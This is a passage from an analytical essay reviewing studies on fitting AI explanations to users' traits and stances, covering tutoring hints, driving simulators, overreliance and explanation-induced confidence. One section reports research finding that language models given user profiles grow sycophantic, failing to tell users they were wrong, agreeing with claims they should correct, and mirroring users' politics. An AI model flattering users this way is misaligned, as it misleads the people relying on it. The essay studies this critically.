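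This result might not be real. Conati and colleagues tested eleven characteristics, one at a time. If none of them mattered and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one $p$-value of .035 or lower would be $1 - 0.965^{11}$, or about 32%. They also left out the six students who never opened an explanation, but couldn't leave out similar students from the other group, where nobody had the option of opening one. So the two groups may have differed in more than the explanations.

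The eleven characteristics included two kinds of curiosity. One, the wish to close gaps in one's knowledge because they feel uncomfortable, is arguably closer to a stance than need for cognition or conscientiousness is. Conati and colleagues report no significant effect for it.

The effect of explanations did depend on reading proficiency. They made the hints less confusing for strong readers and more confusing for weak ones ($p = .0016$). But reading proficiency is an ability, not a habit of thinking, and the obvious remedy is to write less text.

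### Explanations that open by themselves

The results for the two traits suggested that students with a low need for cognition skip explanations, and that students with low conscientiousness learn from them. Students low in both should therefore benefit from a push to read the explanations, so Bahel, Sriram and Conati redesigned the program to provide one (*Personalizing explanations of AI-driven hints to users' characteristics*, 2024).

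In the new version, the first page of the explanation opens automatically beside the hint. If students try to close the explanation within 27 seconds, they see a message about the value of reading it and a prompt to confirm. The 27 seconds is the median time that students with a high need for cognition spent on explanations in the earlier study. The redesign changes how the program delivers explanations but not what they contain, whereas a system that adapted to stances would change their content.

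Bahel and colleagues recruited only students who scored below the earlier group's median on both traits. The median for conscientiousness was 5.5 on a scale from 1 to 7, so a student who scored 5 counted as low. The researchers gave 16 students the original version and 23 the new one, then excluded three from the second group who had received no hints.

| | Original version | New version |
|---|---|---|
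| Students | 16 | 20 |
| Read beyond the first page | 3 (19%) | 14 (70%) |
| Average time looking at explanations, per hint | 6.6 seconds | 34.1 seconds |
| Average learning gain | 0.2 | 0.7 |

(The averages leave out a few outliers, and the times also leave out three students whose eye-tracking data was lost.)

Students with the new version also agreed more strongly that they understood why the program gave hints in general ($p = .04$). Their ratings for understanding specific hints were higher too, but not significantly. Both ratings measure perceived understanding, since nobody tested whether the students could correctly explain why a hint had appeared.

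The increase in reading is easy to believe, and it came mostly from explanations opening automatically. Ten students saw the box that asked them to stay, and seven closed the explanation anyway. Nine students with the original version never opened an explanation. Four saw no need for one, two didn't want the distraction, and three hadn't noticed the button. A bigger button would have helped those three regardless of their personalities.

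The increase in learning is harder to believe. The difference is 2.88 standard deviations, so a random student with the new version would outscore a random student with the original about 98% of the time. Beginners in the meta-analysis of expertise reversal gained 0.505 standard deviations from extra support. It would be surprising if opening the same text automatically did nearly six times as much. A study of this size should be replicated before anyone builds on the result.

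It's also unclear whether the students learned more because they read more. Over both groups together, those who looked at explanations for longer did learn more (a correlation of 0.5). But if the new version raised both reading and learning, pooling the groups would produce a correlation even if the reading itself did nothing. And with the original version, the two students who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little. One of them did worse on the second test than on the first. (Perhaps they read so much because they were struggling.)

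Some students found the explanations in the new version distracting or confusing, and Bahel and colleagues asked six of them why. Two said the explanations were too wordy, two thought the hints were too trivial to need explaining, and two said the windows appeared too often. The redesign couldn't have fixed the wordiness because it didn't change the text. Bahel and colleagues suggest reducing the interruptions by having the program stop opening explanations once a student pays less attention to them. That seems sensible, and it would adapt the program to what students do without requiring a personality test.

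The bigger gap is that no student with higher scores on the traits used the new version. If these students would also learn more from it, the program should open explanations for everyone. The earlier result for conscientiousness gives some reason to think the new version would harm them, but that result had a 32% chance of turning up by luck.

### Who looks at an optional explanation

The best-supported finding about need for cognition is that it affects whether people look at explanations they have to ask for. Conati and colleagues describe two studies by Millecamp and colleagues on music recommendations. When users had to open the explanations themselves, need for cognition changed how the explanations affected their confidence in the playlists they made, but this effect disappeared when the explanations were always visible.

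*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) found an even clearer difference. Participants chose the better of two sets of exercises for a fictional person. When they could request AI advice, those with a low need for cognition did so 21% of the time, compared with 52% for those with a high need.

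Buçinca and colleagues then fitted the help to people's need for cognition. For each question, their system could give no help, an explanation alone, a recommendation with an explanation, or both only on request. It learned from 142 people which of these worked best for each group, either for getting the current answer right or for learning about exercise. The best mix of help differed significantly between the groups for learning ($p = .002$) but not for getting answers right. For learning, people with a low need for cognition got more explanations without recommendations.

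This did not reliably help them learn. In the first experiment, with 316 people, those with a low need for cognition learned more from help chosen for learning than from help chosen for accuracy ($p = .02$), but no more than from getting a recommendation and explanation every time. In the second, with 964 people, neither group's learning differed significantly between the six kinds of support.

The help chosen for accuracy improved accuracy in both experiments, mainly because the system often withheld advice when the AI was wrong. But the researchers gave the system this information about the AI's errors, which wouldn't be available in real use. Everyone who got fitted help got the version for their own group, so neither experiment compared matched with mismatched help.

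The second experiment also shows why it matters which outcome a designer measures. People with a low need for cognition who always got an explanation alone learned more than those who also got a recommendation ($p = .04$). But they also overrelied on the AI more, making more mistakes when it was wrong ($p = .04$).

Cau and Spano report the main contrary finding. They had 288 people decide whether to approve loans, and 192 saw one of four kinds of explanation (similar applications, feature importance, if-then rules or counterfactuals). Among these 192, need for cognition made no significant difference to accuracy ($p = .78$) or to how difficult people found the task ($p = .47$). They suggest that the task was so complex and unfamiliar that the trait stopped mattering. Another possible reason is that the explanations were always on screen, so nobody had to make the effort to ask for one.

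However, they tested whether one group did better overall, not whether the two groups did best with different explanations, so their data could still contain a crossover. They also split people at the median, as most of these studies do, which puts people with nearly identical scores into opposite groups.

In the loan study, participants saw the explanation along with the AI's prediction, its confidence and its accuracy on past cases, which is the kind of evidence the second pharmacologist wants. People with a low need for cognition and people with a high one both said the explanation mattered more to their decisions than the other information. When they ranked the other three items, the low group put the prediction above the accuracy, and the high group had no significant preference. So a questionnaire on need for cognition probably wouldn't pick out the people who care most about a track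 record.

There are exceptions to the pattern. Cau and Spano describe a study of nutrition advice by Gajos and Mamykina, in which people with a high need for cognition learned more from explanations that everyone saw. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) found that need for cognition did not predict whether people used AI for a task ($p = .50$), although their general attitude towards AI did ($p < .001$). If the trait mostly determines who clicks, a designer may not need to measure it, because showing everyone a short explanation would reach the people who don't click and only slightly inconvenience those who would have clicked anyway.

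### A filter for toxic comments

Nimmo, Constantinides and colleagues are much more sceptical about personalisation in *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024). They asked 149 people to imagine working for a social media company and to check comments that an AI system had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Each person had 20 minutes to check as many of 100 comments as they could.

The explanations showed the ten words that had most influenced each label. One commenter complained that "bastard" had been a perfectly good word for centuries but was no longer acceptable. The explanation gave that word a weight of 0.829 towards "toxic" and no other word a weight above 0.030. A reader could guess from this that the filter was reacting to the word itself and not to how the writer had used it.

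Afterwards, participants answered 12 questions about how the system worked, for up to 15 points. Nimmo and colleagues call this score actual understanding. They also measured how well participants thought they understood the system, how much they trusted it and how engaged they were, and tried to predict all four outcomes from age, gender, experience with AI and five personality traits.

Only age and openness (a trait that includes curiosity and interest in new ideas) predicted actual understanding, and both predicted less of it. On average, someone 20 years older scored about 1.1 points lower, and someone one point higher on the seven-point openness scale scored about 0.5 points lower. Together, age and the five traits explained about 11% of the variance. Experience with AI did not predict any of the outcomes, though few participants had much of it (the highest score was 6 on a scale from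 0 to 10).

The result for openness is odd, since we would expect curious people to understand more. Nimmo and colleagues suspect the personality test, which had only two items per trait and is known to measure openness less well than longer tests do. But random error in a test usually makes a real link harder to detect, and rarely produces one in the opposite direction. Chance is at least as plausible an explanation. With five traits and four outcomes, there were 20 possible links, so we'd expect about one to be significant even if personality had no effect. Two were significant, and they linked openness to lower understanding and lower trust.

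Nimmo and colleagues conclude that ordinary users may be more alike than different, and that designers should first deal with larger groups, such as data scientists, subject experts and regulators. But their participants' understanding scores varied quite a lot, with a standard deviation of about 2.7 points out of 15, judging by the regression coefficients. Knowing a person's age and all five traits would reduce the typical error in predicting their score only to about 2.6 points. Some of the remaining variation must come from the test itself, but much of it could come from differences between people that the study didn't measure. A person's stance could be one of them, although nothing in the study suggests that it is.

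### Why both results can be true

The tutoring studies seem to support personalisation and the comment study seems to count against it, but they asked different questions. Suppose a person's score $y$ depends on a trait $t$ and on which of two explanations the person gets, with $e = 0$ for one and $e = 1$ for the other:

$$y = a + b\,t + c\,e + d\,(t \times e).$$

Here $b$ is the effect of the trait with the first explanation, $c$ is the advantage of the second explanation for someone with $t = 0$, and $d$ is how much that advantage changes with the trait. Fitting explanations to the trait can only raise scores if $d$ isn't zero. Conati and colleagues could estimate $d$ because some of their students got explanations and others didn't. Nimmo and colleagues gave everyone the same kind, which fixes $e$ at 1 and leaves

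$$y = (a + c) + (b + d)\,t.$$

Their study can only estimate the sum $b + d$, which could be zero even if $d$ is large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that curious and incurious people both score 10 when they see important words, but that curious people score 12 and incurious people 8 when they see examples of similar comments instead. Curiosity would not predict scores in a study that used only important words, but a designer who knew who was curious could still raise the average by giving those people the examples.

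Older participants scored lower, but this doesn't show that they need a different explanation from younger participants, because a clearer explanation might help people of every age equally.

The two lines of work also differed in their participants and in how they presented explanations. The tutoring program's students had to know some computer science, spent more than two hours on the study, and could ignore the explanations in the original version. The people who checked comments were mostly new to AI, and the explanations they got were always in view. Nimmo and colleagues didn't measure need for cognition, which they name as a promising trait for future work. Researchers in neither line of work asked people how they weigh mechanisms, uncertainty or different kinds of evidence.

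Few other studies help answer this question. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* found only four papers that assessed personal traits. One found that traits had no significant effect on how people judged the explanations, and another found that people who are easily satisfied were more satisfied with the explanations.

Ahn, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, came closer to studying stances by asking about decision-making style, which includes whether people go by hunches or search thoroughly for information. Unlike Nimmo and colleagues, they also varied the explanations. Their participants read about decisions such as a refused loan and rated six styles of explanation. For example, one style listed all the reasons for the decision, and another compared the applicant with someone who had got the loan. The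 ratings varied with decision-making style, but also with demographics and the kind of decision. Because participants were rating written scenarios, the results show which explanations different people value, but not which ones would help them judge whether the AI was right.

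## What users like and what helps them in a driving simulator

Ahn and colleagues' participants said which explanations they valued, and a designer might treat such answers as evidence of their stances. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (posted online in 2025; first appeared at a human–robot interaction conference in March 2024), Silva, Schrum and colleagues tested a system that chose explanations by what people said they liked, when those people then had to act on them. People accepted more wrong advice from this system than from one that also took their mistakes into account.

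### Catching bad directions

Participants steered a simulated self-driving car through a city with a seven-by-seven grid of streets. The roadblocks moved between tasks, so nobody could memorise a route. At each junction, an AI system suggested a direction and explained it in one of three formats:

- a sentence, such as one that recommended going straight "because it is the shortest path to the goal"
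- a picture of the road ahead with the important parts highlighted
- a decision tree, which is a flowchart of true-or-false checks, with the path to the suggestion highlighted.

About 30% of the suggestions were wrong, and the researchers told participants how to spot them. Good suggestions came with reasons about the route or obstacles on it, while wrong ones came with irrelevant reasons, such as the weather or the car radio. For example, one recommended a left turn "because the president's motorcade is in town." Anyone who understood the explanations could therefore catch nearly every mistake. Some participants noticed that a suggestion was wrong but followed it anyway, because it pointed towards the goal and they hoped it would be right this time.

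A standard search program found the routes, and the researchers wrote the explanations by hand. The explanations therefore didn't faithfully describe how the system chose a direction, but they let the researchers compare formats under controlled conditions.

In the first study, 30 people did three tasks with each format. They liked sentences best, pictures second and trees least, and all the differences were significant. They also overrelied on the system less with sentences than with pictures ($p = .002$). Trees took the longest to read, but people made fewer consecutive mistakes with them, perhaps because a flowchart makes it easier to see what went wrong last time.

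Silva and colleagues then grouped people by their favourite format and found no sign that they performed best with it. This is weak evidence, because sentences were so popular that the other groups were probably tiny, and the study could easily have missed a real benefit. Over the whole sample, people liked sentences most and also performed best with them on most measures.

An earlier study by two of the same researchers, *Towards Reconciling Usability and Usefulness of Explainable AI Methodologies* (Tambwekar and Gombolay, 2023), gives better evidence of a gap between what people like and what helps them. In the study, 231 people predicted what a self-driving car would do on a highway, before and after they saw an explanation of how it made decisions. The explanation was a decision tree, one of two written descriptions, or a list of if-else rules like a computer program. All four came from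 the same decision tree, so they differed only in format. People rated text as more usable than the tree, but the tree was more helpful for predicting the car's actions.

The result shows that a designer who picked the highest-rated format would have picked the wrong one for helping people predict the car. But each participant saw only one format, so the result compares averages and doesn't show that any individual would do worse with their own favourite.

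### Balancing preference against performance

In Silva and colleagues' second study, 60 people went back to the simulated city, and the system now chose a format at each junction. After every turn, it asked whether they would like more explanations in that format. It also kept track of how often they made mistakes with each one. From these records it worked out two sets of probabilities for choosing among the three formats, $d_P$ based on preference and $d_T$ based on performance. It then combined them:

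$$d_B = \lambda\, d_P + (1 - \lambda)\, d_T.$$

The weight $\lambda$ comes from a neural network that predicts which way the person will go. If the network predicts the correct turn, $\lambda$ is the probability it gives to that turn. If it predicts a wrong turn, $\lambda$ is one minus the probability it gives to that wrong turn. The system therefore mostly follows people's preferences when they seem likely to get the junction right, and mostly ignores those preferences when a mistake seems likely.

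Suppose someone likes pictures but makes the fewest mistakes with sentences. With invented numbers, the probabilities might look like this:

| | Sentence | Picture | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference, $d_P$ | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Performance, $d_T$ | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Balanced, 90% sure of a correct turn ($\lambda = 0.9$) | 0.24 | 0.64 | 0.12 |
| Balanced, 80% sure of a wrong turn ($\lambda = 0.2$) | 0.52 | 0.22 | 0.26 |

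At the easy junction, this person will probably get a picture. At the hard one, a sentence is the most likely choice, with a probability of $0.2 \times 0.20 + 0.8 \times 0.60 = 0.52$.

Each participant tried the balanced method and one of four others. Twelve people compared it with a method that followed only their preferences. The preference-only method got more "yes" answers during the drive ($p = .02$), but people overrelied on the system more ($p = .018$) and took more unnecessary steps ($p = .038$). In a survey straight after the drive, they rated the preference-only method no better at suiting their preferences, and if anything slightly worse ($p = .117$). So their answers at each junction didn't even predict their survey answers very well.

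Balancing also led to less overreliance than choosing formats at random ($p = .033$). It did not differ significantly from a method that considered only performance, or from giving everyone the sentence.

These comparisons are small, with 12 people in each except the performance-only one, which had 24. Silva and colleagues report 20 tests across the four comparisons. If the methods were all equally good, we would expect about one test to be significant by chance, but five were. The measures overlap, so this isn't strong proof, but chance probably doesn't explain all of the significant results.

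The tie with the sentence is a problem for personalisation, because it suggests that a simple rule may do as well as a neural network that models each driver. Silva and colleagues answer that designers usually don't know the best format in advance, and that balancing could let them skip the study needed to find out. Twelve people are also too few to show that two methods are equally good. However, the balanced method needed the correct turn at every junction, both to count mistakes and to set $\lambda$, and a system that always had this information could just tell the driver where to turn. Designers who test formats on a few dozen people need the right answers only for the test cases.

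### What this means for inferring stances

A system that learned people's stances from what they liked would work much like the preference-only method. The short quiz in the drug study also asked people which kind of explanation they would rather have. Most participants in that study preferred the versions written for their own group. People may like an explanation because it is easy to read or satisfying, as well as because it meets their standards of evidence. In the simulator, the least popular format was also the slowest to read, but it best kept people from repeating their mistakes.

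A defender of stances can reply that a stance is more than a preference for a format. The sentence, the picture and the tree all offered the same kind of evidence, namely features of the road and the surroundings. None showed people how often the system had been right at similar junctions or let them ask for more about the mechanism. The sceptical pharmacologist would have found the same thing missing from all three. Silva and colleagues point out that they chose between formats and did not adapt the explanations' content.

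This reply is right about what the study tested. Fitting the evidence to a person's stance might still help, even if fitting the format to their taste does not. But if stances are more than tastes, designers have even less reason to infer them from thumbs-up ratings.

### Confidence without accuracy

Studies from 2026 give another reason to distrust how people feel about an explanation. In Hong and Roth (2026), *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, 28 volunteers saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer a slightly changed question. When they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

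Some people changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because a detail in the explanation sounded relevant. In one case, GPT-4's explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

Hong and Roth also had language models make the same kind of predictions. Explanations raised the models' accuracy by 15 to 32 percentage points on average, compared with 2 points for people. A designer who tested explanations only on simulated users, such as the personas in the drug study, could greatly overestimate how much the explanations help people.

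*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separated the effect of an AI system's answer from that of its explanation. Participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence rose over the three stages ($p = .029$). The study was small (its test statistics suggest about 27 people), but it found no sign that the explanations improved participants' answers.

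In the largest of these experiments, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, 2026) asked 320 people to judge whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o. Three quarters also saw a written explanation, which was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

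Explanations made no significant difference to accuracy ($p = .44$). But people who read neutral explanations followed the AI more often than people who saw only its prediction ($p = .03$). An exploratory analysis suggests that much of the increase came from cases in which the AI was wrong, which would explain why relying on it more didn't improve accuracy. The neutral explanations had the clearest effect, so an explanation doesn't have to sound persuasive to encourage overreliance. Extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some people off.

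Explanations don't always make people more confident. In an experiment from *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, average confidence was 5.78 out of 7 with an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, 5.70 with an explanation of its verdict, and 5.78 with no explanation. People were more confident when the AI was more certain ($p < .001$), so they paid attention to the kind of information the second pharmacologist asks for.

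Participants in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) welcomed explanations, but the explanations didn't significantly change how much advice they accepted or how confident they were. Eye tracking showed that people looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be checking, so reading the explanation seems to have replaced some of the checking.

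In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, explanations that pointed to specific evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Readers can check such an explanation against the question. This suggests that designers should ask whether an explanation gives people something to check, which is separate from whether they enjoy reading it.

### When fitting becomes flattery

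Another objection is that fitting explanations to people may mean telling them what they want to hear. The best evidence that fitted explanations can persuade people comes from *MisinfoEval* (Gabriel, Lyu and colleagues, 2024), which used them to correct false beliefs.

Participants judged whether news headlines were true, then saw a label with the answer and an explanation by GPT-4. For the personalised versions, the researchers told GPT-4 to appeal to a reader with a particular level of education, gender, race, age and political leaning. One false headline claimed that special forces had arrested Anthony Fauci, a US government scientist. The version for a young, conservative white man without much education addressed him as "mate" and included a warning not to believe everything he read online.

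Explanations that fitted the reader on at least two of the five attributes led to 85.89% accuracy, compared with 76.65% in the comparison group ($p = .008$). Gabriel and colleagues describe that group inconsistently, saying in one place that its explanations weren't personalised and in another that they fitted the readers poorly. If the second description is right, the experiment compared matched and mismatched explanations, which the drug study didn't do, but the difference might mainly reflect the harm done by a bad fit. In an earlier experiment with different participants and a different procedure, people who read unpersonalised GPT-4 explanations reached 93.88%.

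The labels were always correct, so the more people trusted them, the better they did. If a label were wrong and people followed it just as readily, we estimate that accuracy on that headline would be about 14% with a well-fitted explanation and 23% without one. Accuracy would be lower with the fitted explanation because it makes people more likely to follow the label.

Other signs suggest that people weren't weighing the evidence very closely. In the earlier experiment, accuracy rose to 79.25% with a label alone, but to 90.98% when a sentence added that an AI model had checked the claim, without giving any facts about the headline. The researchers also had GPT-4 explain all 373 headlines. About 24% of the explanations used faulty reasoning to support the correct label, so a reader could easily reach the right answer for a bad reason.

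The personalisation used static attributes and political leaning rather than stances. It also changed GPT-4's style in uncomfortable ways. The language was more formal and harder to read when the model was told that the reader was educated, and the least formal of all the versions tested when it was told that the reader was black. A profile of how someone weighs evidence would at least give a model less basis for assuming how people of a certain race like to talk.

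### Profiles that make models agree

More recently, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied sycophancy directly in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. They collected two weeks of real chatbot conversations from 38 people. They then asked five models for advice about everyday conflicts, using stories from an online forum whose readers had decided that the person asking was in the wrong. They counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the person asking had done anything wrong.

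Personalising models with a short profile of the user, which a model had written from their conversations, raised the rate of sycophantic replies by 45 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for GPT 5.1 or Llama 4 Scout.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on messages written for invented users. It counted only inappropriate agreement, in which a model agrees with a claim it should have corrected or qualified. Giving the models a one-paragraph profile of the matching user raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different user made little difference, so the problem seems to come from the profile matching the user, not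 just from having a profile.

Neither study used a profile of a person's epistemic stance. Such a profile could be safer, since "wants to see each causal step" doesn't reveal which conclusion the person hopes for. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues also varied how open the user seemed to disagreement, which is closer to a stance. Without any profile, models agreed inappropriately with 34.2% of messages from the least open users and 14.0% of those from the most open, though the messages may also have differed in other ways. A system that learned how a person reacts to contrary evidence could still show less of it to the people who need it most.

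### Choosing facts and changing claims

One answer to this objection is that a system can show the two pharmacologists different facts without changing what it claims. It would be changing its claim if it told the first that the evidence is strong and the second that it is weak.

*OP-Bench* (2026), a test of over-personalised chatbots, distinguishes several kinds of sycophancy, including fact-level and value-level. In fact-level sycophancy, a model accepts a false statement, such as that fenofibrate binds a protein it doesn't. Value-level sycophancy concerns exaggerated value claims; a model might agree with the first pharmacologist that track records are worthless. A system can avoid both and still let her read about the mechanism first.

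A designer can compare the two explanations to check for changed claims. If they contradict each other, the system has changed more than which facts it shows. But explanations can pass this check and still mislead. Suppose the system found a plausible pathway for each of its last 100 predictions, and only 30 of them held up in trials. These numbers are invented, but the second pharmacologist has seen something like this happen. If the first pharmacologist sees only the pathway for fenofibrate, everything she reads may be true, yet she will probably be too hopeful because the 70 failed predictions also had plausible pathways.

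The political part of Jain and colleagues' study shows that a model can mirror a reader's views through what it chooses to explain, without saying anything false. They asked models to explain one policy that the US government could adopt on a topic such as immigration or taxes, and let the model choose the policy. When a model had correctly inferred someone's politics from their conversations, that person rated its explanations as closer to their own views, by roughly 0.25 to 0.5 points on a four-point scale.

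So accuracy isn't enough, and every reader should get the facts that could change the decision, such as a 30% success rate, even if they would never ask for them. The system could then use a person's stance to decide what to put first and what to explain at length. This makes the explanation a little longer and less closely fitted to the person. Someone also has to decide which facts are important enough to give everyone, and people with different stances will disagree about that.

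### Whether people should be able to compare explanations

Fitted explanations also make it harder for people to compare how a system has treated them. Suppose a bank's AI system refuses loans to two applicants with nearly identical finances. It tells one that she would have got the loan with €200 more monthly income, and the other that he would have got it with two fewer missed payments. Both explanations could be true of both people. But if the system chose the explanations by what each applicant finds convincing, she may look for extra work while he waits for his record to improve, and neither will know about the other option. They also can't easily tell whether the bank applied the same rules to both.

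EU law gives people some protection here. In case C-203/22, an Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. According to the Austrian court, however, the assessment had treated her as not creditworthy. An expert for the court wanted her to get a list of scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check what Dun & Bradstreet told her.

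In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a person in this position can demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand, so a complex formula or a description of every step doesn't qualify. A counterfactual explanation of how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the authority or court, which decides how much the person can see. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the decision also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

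The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful, so a merely convincing one is not enough. The clarity requirement seems to allow different wording for different readers. The Court did not decide whether two people's explanations must be comparable. Its remark about counterfactuals wouldn't settle the bank example either, because both applicants received a true counterfactual.

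A good reason not to make explanations identical is that a text that suits a loan officer may be useless to an applicant, and an applicant who can't understand an explanation can't contest the decision. But explanations can be comparable without being identical. The bank could give both applicants the same short list of the factors that counted most and the main changes that would have reversed the decision, and adapt only the rest. It could also let each of them read the versions meant for other kinds of reader, without revealing anyone else's data.

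The two pharmacologists have no such right under this ruling, because the prediction about fenofibrate isn't a decision about either of them. They may still have to decide together whether to test the drug. If each has read only an explanation fitted to them, they could argue for a while before realising that they have different facts. Once they compare notes, they may do better than two colleagues who read the same explanation, since between them they know both the mechanism and the track record. This works only if both explanations describe the same prediction. ADDEx uses a separate model for each persona, so its users might be comparing explanations of two different predictions.

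## Measuring how people weigh mechanism, uncertainty and evidence

What people like is a poor guide to their stances, so designers need another way to measure those stances. Psychologists have measured something close to each part of a stance (interest in mechanism, reactions to uncertainty and the weighing of evidence), but mostly in separate studies. A quiz short enough for a busy pharmacologist will probably put many people in the wrong group.

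### Explanation fiends and explanation foes

The clearest evidence that people differ in how much mechanism they want explained comes from marketing research. In *Explanation Fiends and Foes*, Fernbach, Sloman and colleagues (2013) explained unusual new products to people in more or less detail. One product was a tinted food wrapper, and the University of Colorado Boulder (2012) quotes two of its explanations in *Consumers differ in desire for explanation, says new CU-Brown University study*. The short one was that the wrapper's "white coloring protects food from light that causes it to spoil." The long one was that light makes atoms in the tint oscillate, and these atoms absorb the light's energy and reflect it before it can break the bonds between amino acids in the food.

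Participants also took the cognitive reflection test, a set of three puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. Zemla and Corral (2024), who used a version of the test in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, give this example: soup and crackers cost $4.50 together, and the soup costs $4 more than the crackers. How much do the crackers cost? The tempting answer is $0.50, but then the soup alone would cost $4.50. The right answer is $0.25.

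The press release *Consumers differ in desire for explanation, new study says* (2012) describes four experiments. In the first, 127 people read about four products at four levels of detail and rated how well they understood them. People who scored low on a test felt they understood better with less detail, while high scorers felt they understood best with the most detail. Fernbach and colleagues call the high scorers "explanation fiends" and the low scorers, who are more common, "explanation foes".

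This is a crossover interaction, which the drug study couldn't have found. The second experiment, with 223 people, found a similar pattern in how strongly people preferred a premium product to a cheaper generic one. In the third, the two groups differed only in their response to details about how a product works, so a dislike of reading alone doesn't explain the foes' responses.

However, the cognitive reflection test could easily misclassify the second pharmacologist. Sloman explains in The Brown Daily Herald's *Consumer behavior study provides marketing insight* (2012) that the score reflects people's tendency to use intuition. The second pharmacologist distrusts mechanisms because he has thought hard about how often they fail. He would probably get the soup puzzle right, so a system that relied on the test would classify him as a fiend and give him a longer account of the pathway. The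 experiments varied how much people read about how a product works, but did not vary whether they read about how often it works.

### Feeling that you understand

People often believe they understand how something works until they try to explain it, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. In their fourth experiment, Fernbach and colleagues gave people shallow explanations of products, then had some of them explain the products themselves, rate their understanding again and name a price they would pay. Low scorers started out confident, but their ratings fell sharply when they tried to explain. High scorers started out more cautious, and their ratings didn't change.

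The average price that low scorers would pay fell from $8 to less than $6, while the average for high scorers rose from less than $6 to about $8.50. Fernbach proposes that people will pay more for a product when they feel they understand it better. That fits the low scorers, but the high scorers would pay more without feeling that they understood the product any better, so something else must have affected them.

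A marketer may be happy if a foe feels satisfied with a short explanation (the consumer goods company Unilever supported the research), but for an AI system this could be a bad result. Giving foes the version they prefer would leave their illusion of understanding intact, and a doctor who wrongly believes she understands a prediction has less reason to check it. So the crossover in felt understanding gives us no reason to expect one in how well people judge predictions. Foes might even judge them better with the detailed version, because it makes them less sure of themselves.

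The link between the test and the illusion also appears outside marketing. Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, had 255 students rate how well they understood eight events in Colombian history, such as the founding of the FARC guerrilla group. Each student then wrote an explanation of one event and rated their understanding of it again. The ratings fell by an average of 0.99 points on a seven-point scale, and fell less for students who scored higher on the cognitive reflection test ($p < .001$).

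Students who had taken university courses on Colombian history also lowered their ratings less. The average drop ranged from 0.52 points for one event to 1.57 for another, though some of that spread is probably chance because each student explained only one event. If a designer used such a drop to identify foes, the result would depend partly on what people had studied and which topic the designer picked.

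Zemla and Corral found that seeing a device's mechanism can make people in general feel they understand it less. They asked 329 students how well they understood 41 devices, such as a stapler and a ballpoint pen. Half the students saw a picture of each device in one piece, and half saw its parts. The average rating was 5.37 out of 7 for whole devices and 4.22 when the parts were showing. Zemla and Corral think that people who see a whole stapler partly rate how well they know how to use it, and that seeing the parts makes them think about how it works.

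A second experiment, with 381 students, used no pictures. Instead, some students answered a true-or-false question about an unrelated mechanism before each rating, such as whether scars heal because the body releases serotonin into the wound. This lowered their average rating to 4.84, compared with 5.11 for students who got no such questions. Ratings of understanding therefore depend on what people were thinking about just beforehand, which is a problem for anyone using them in a stance quiz.

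In Zemla and Corral's first experiment, people who scored high on the cognitive reflection test rated their understanding lower ($p = .01$), but in the second, scores made no significant difference to the ratings. This doesn't contradict Fernbach and colleagues, because Zemla and Corral tested whether high scorers gave lower ratings overall, not whether seeing the parts affected high and low scorers differently.

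Technical language may also affect how people rate explanations. In *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, Cruz and Lombrozo ran nine experiments with 6,698 people to find out when and why jargon makes explanations more satisfying even though it makes them harder to understand. The long explanation of the food wrapper describes more of the mechanism than the short one, but it also uses more technical words. Someone who prefers it might care about mechanism, or might just be impressed by the jargon. A quiz that offers a choice between a detailed, technical explanation and a short, plain one can't distinguish between these reasons.

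### Reactions to uncertainty

*Public understanding of preprints*, a study of how people make sense of news about unreviewed research, measured whether people like to learn about preliminary findings and the limits of evidence. It used a questionnaire called Preference for Information about Uncertain Science, in which people rate seven statements from 1 to 5, including "Science journalists should describe the uncertainties or unknowns when reporting about a scientific discovery."

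The questionnaire's reliability, meaning how well people's answers to its statements agree with one another, ranged from 0.74 to 0.92 in that study's datasets, out of a maximum of 1. That is respectable for seven statements. But the questionnaire is about what people like to read and what they think journalists should do, so it mostly measures explanation preference. Someone can sincerely want journalists to report uncertainty and then ignore it when making a decision.

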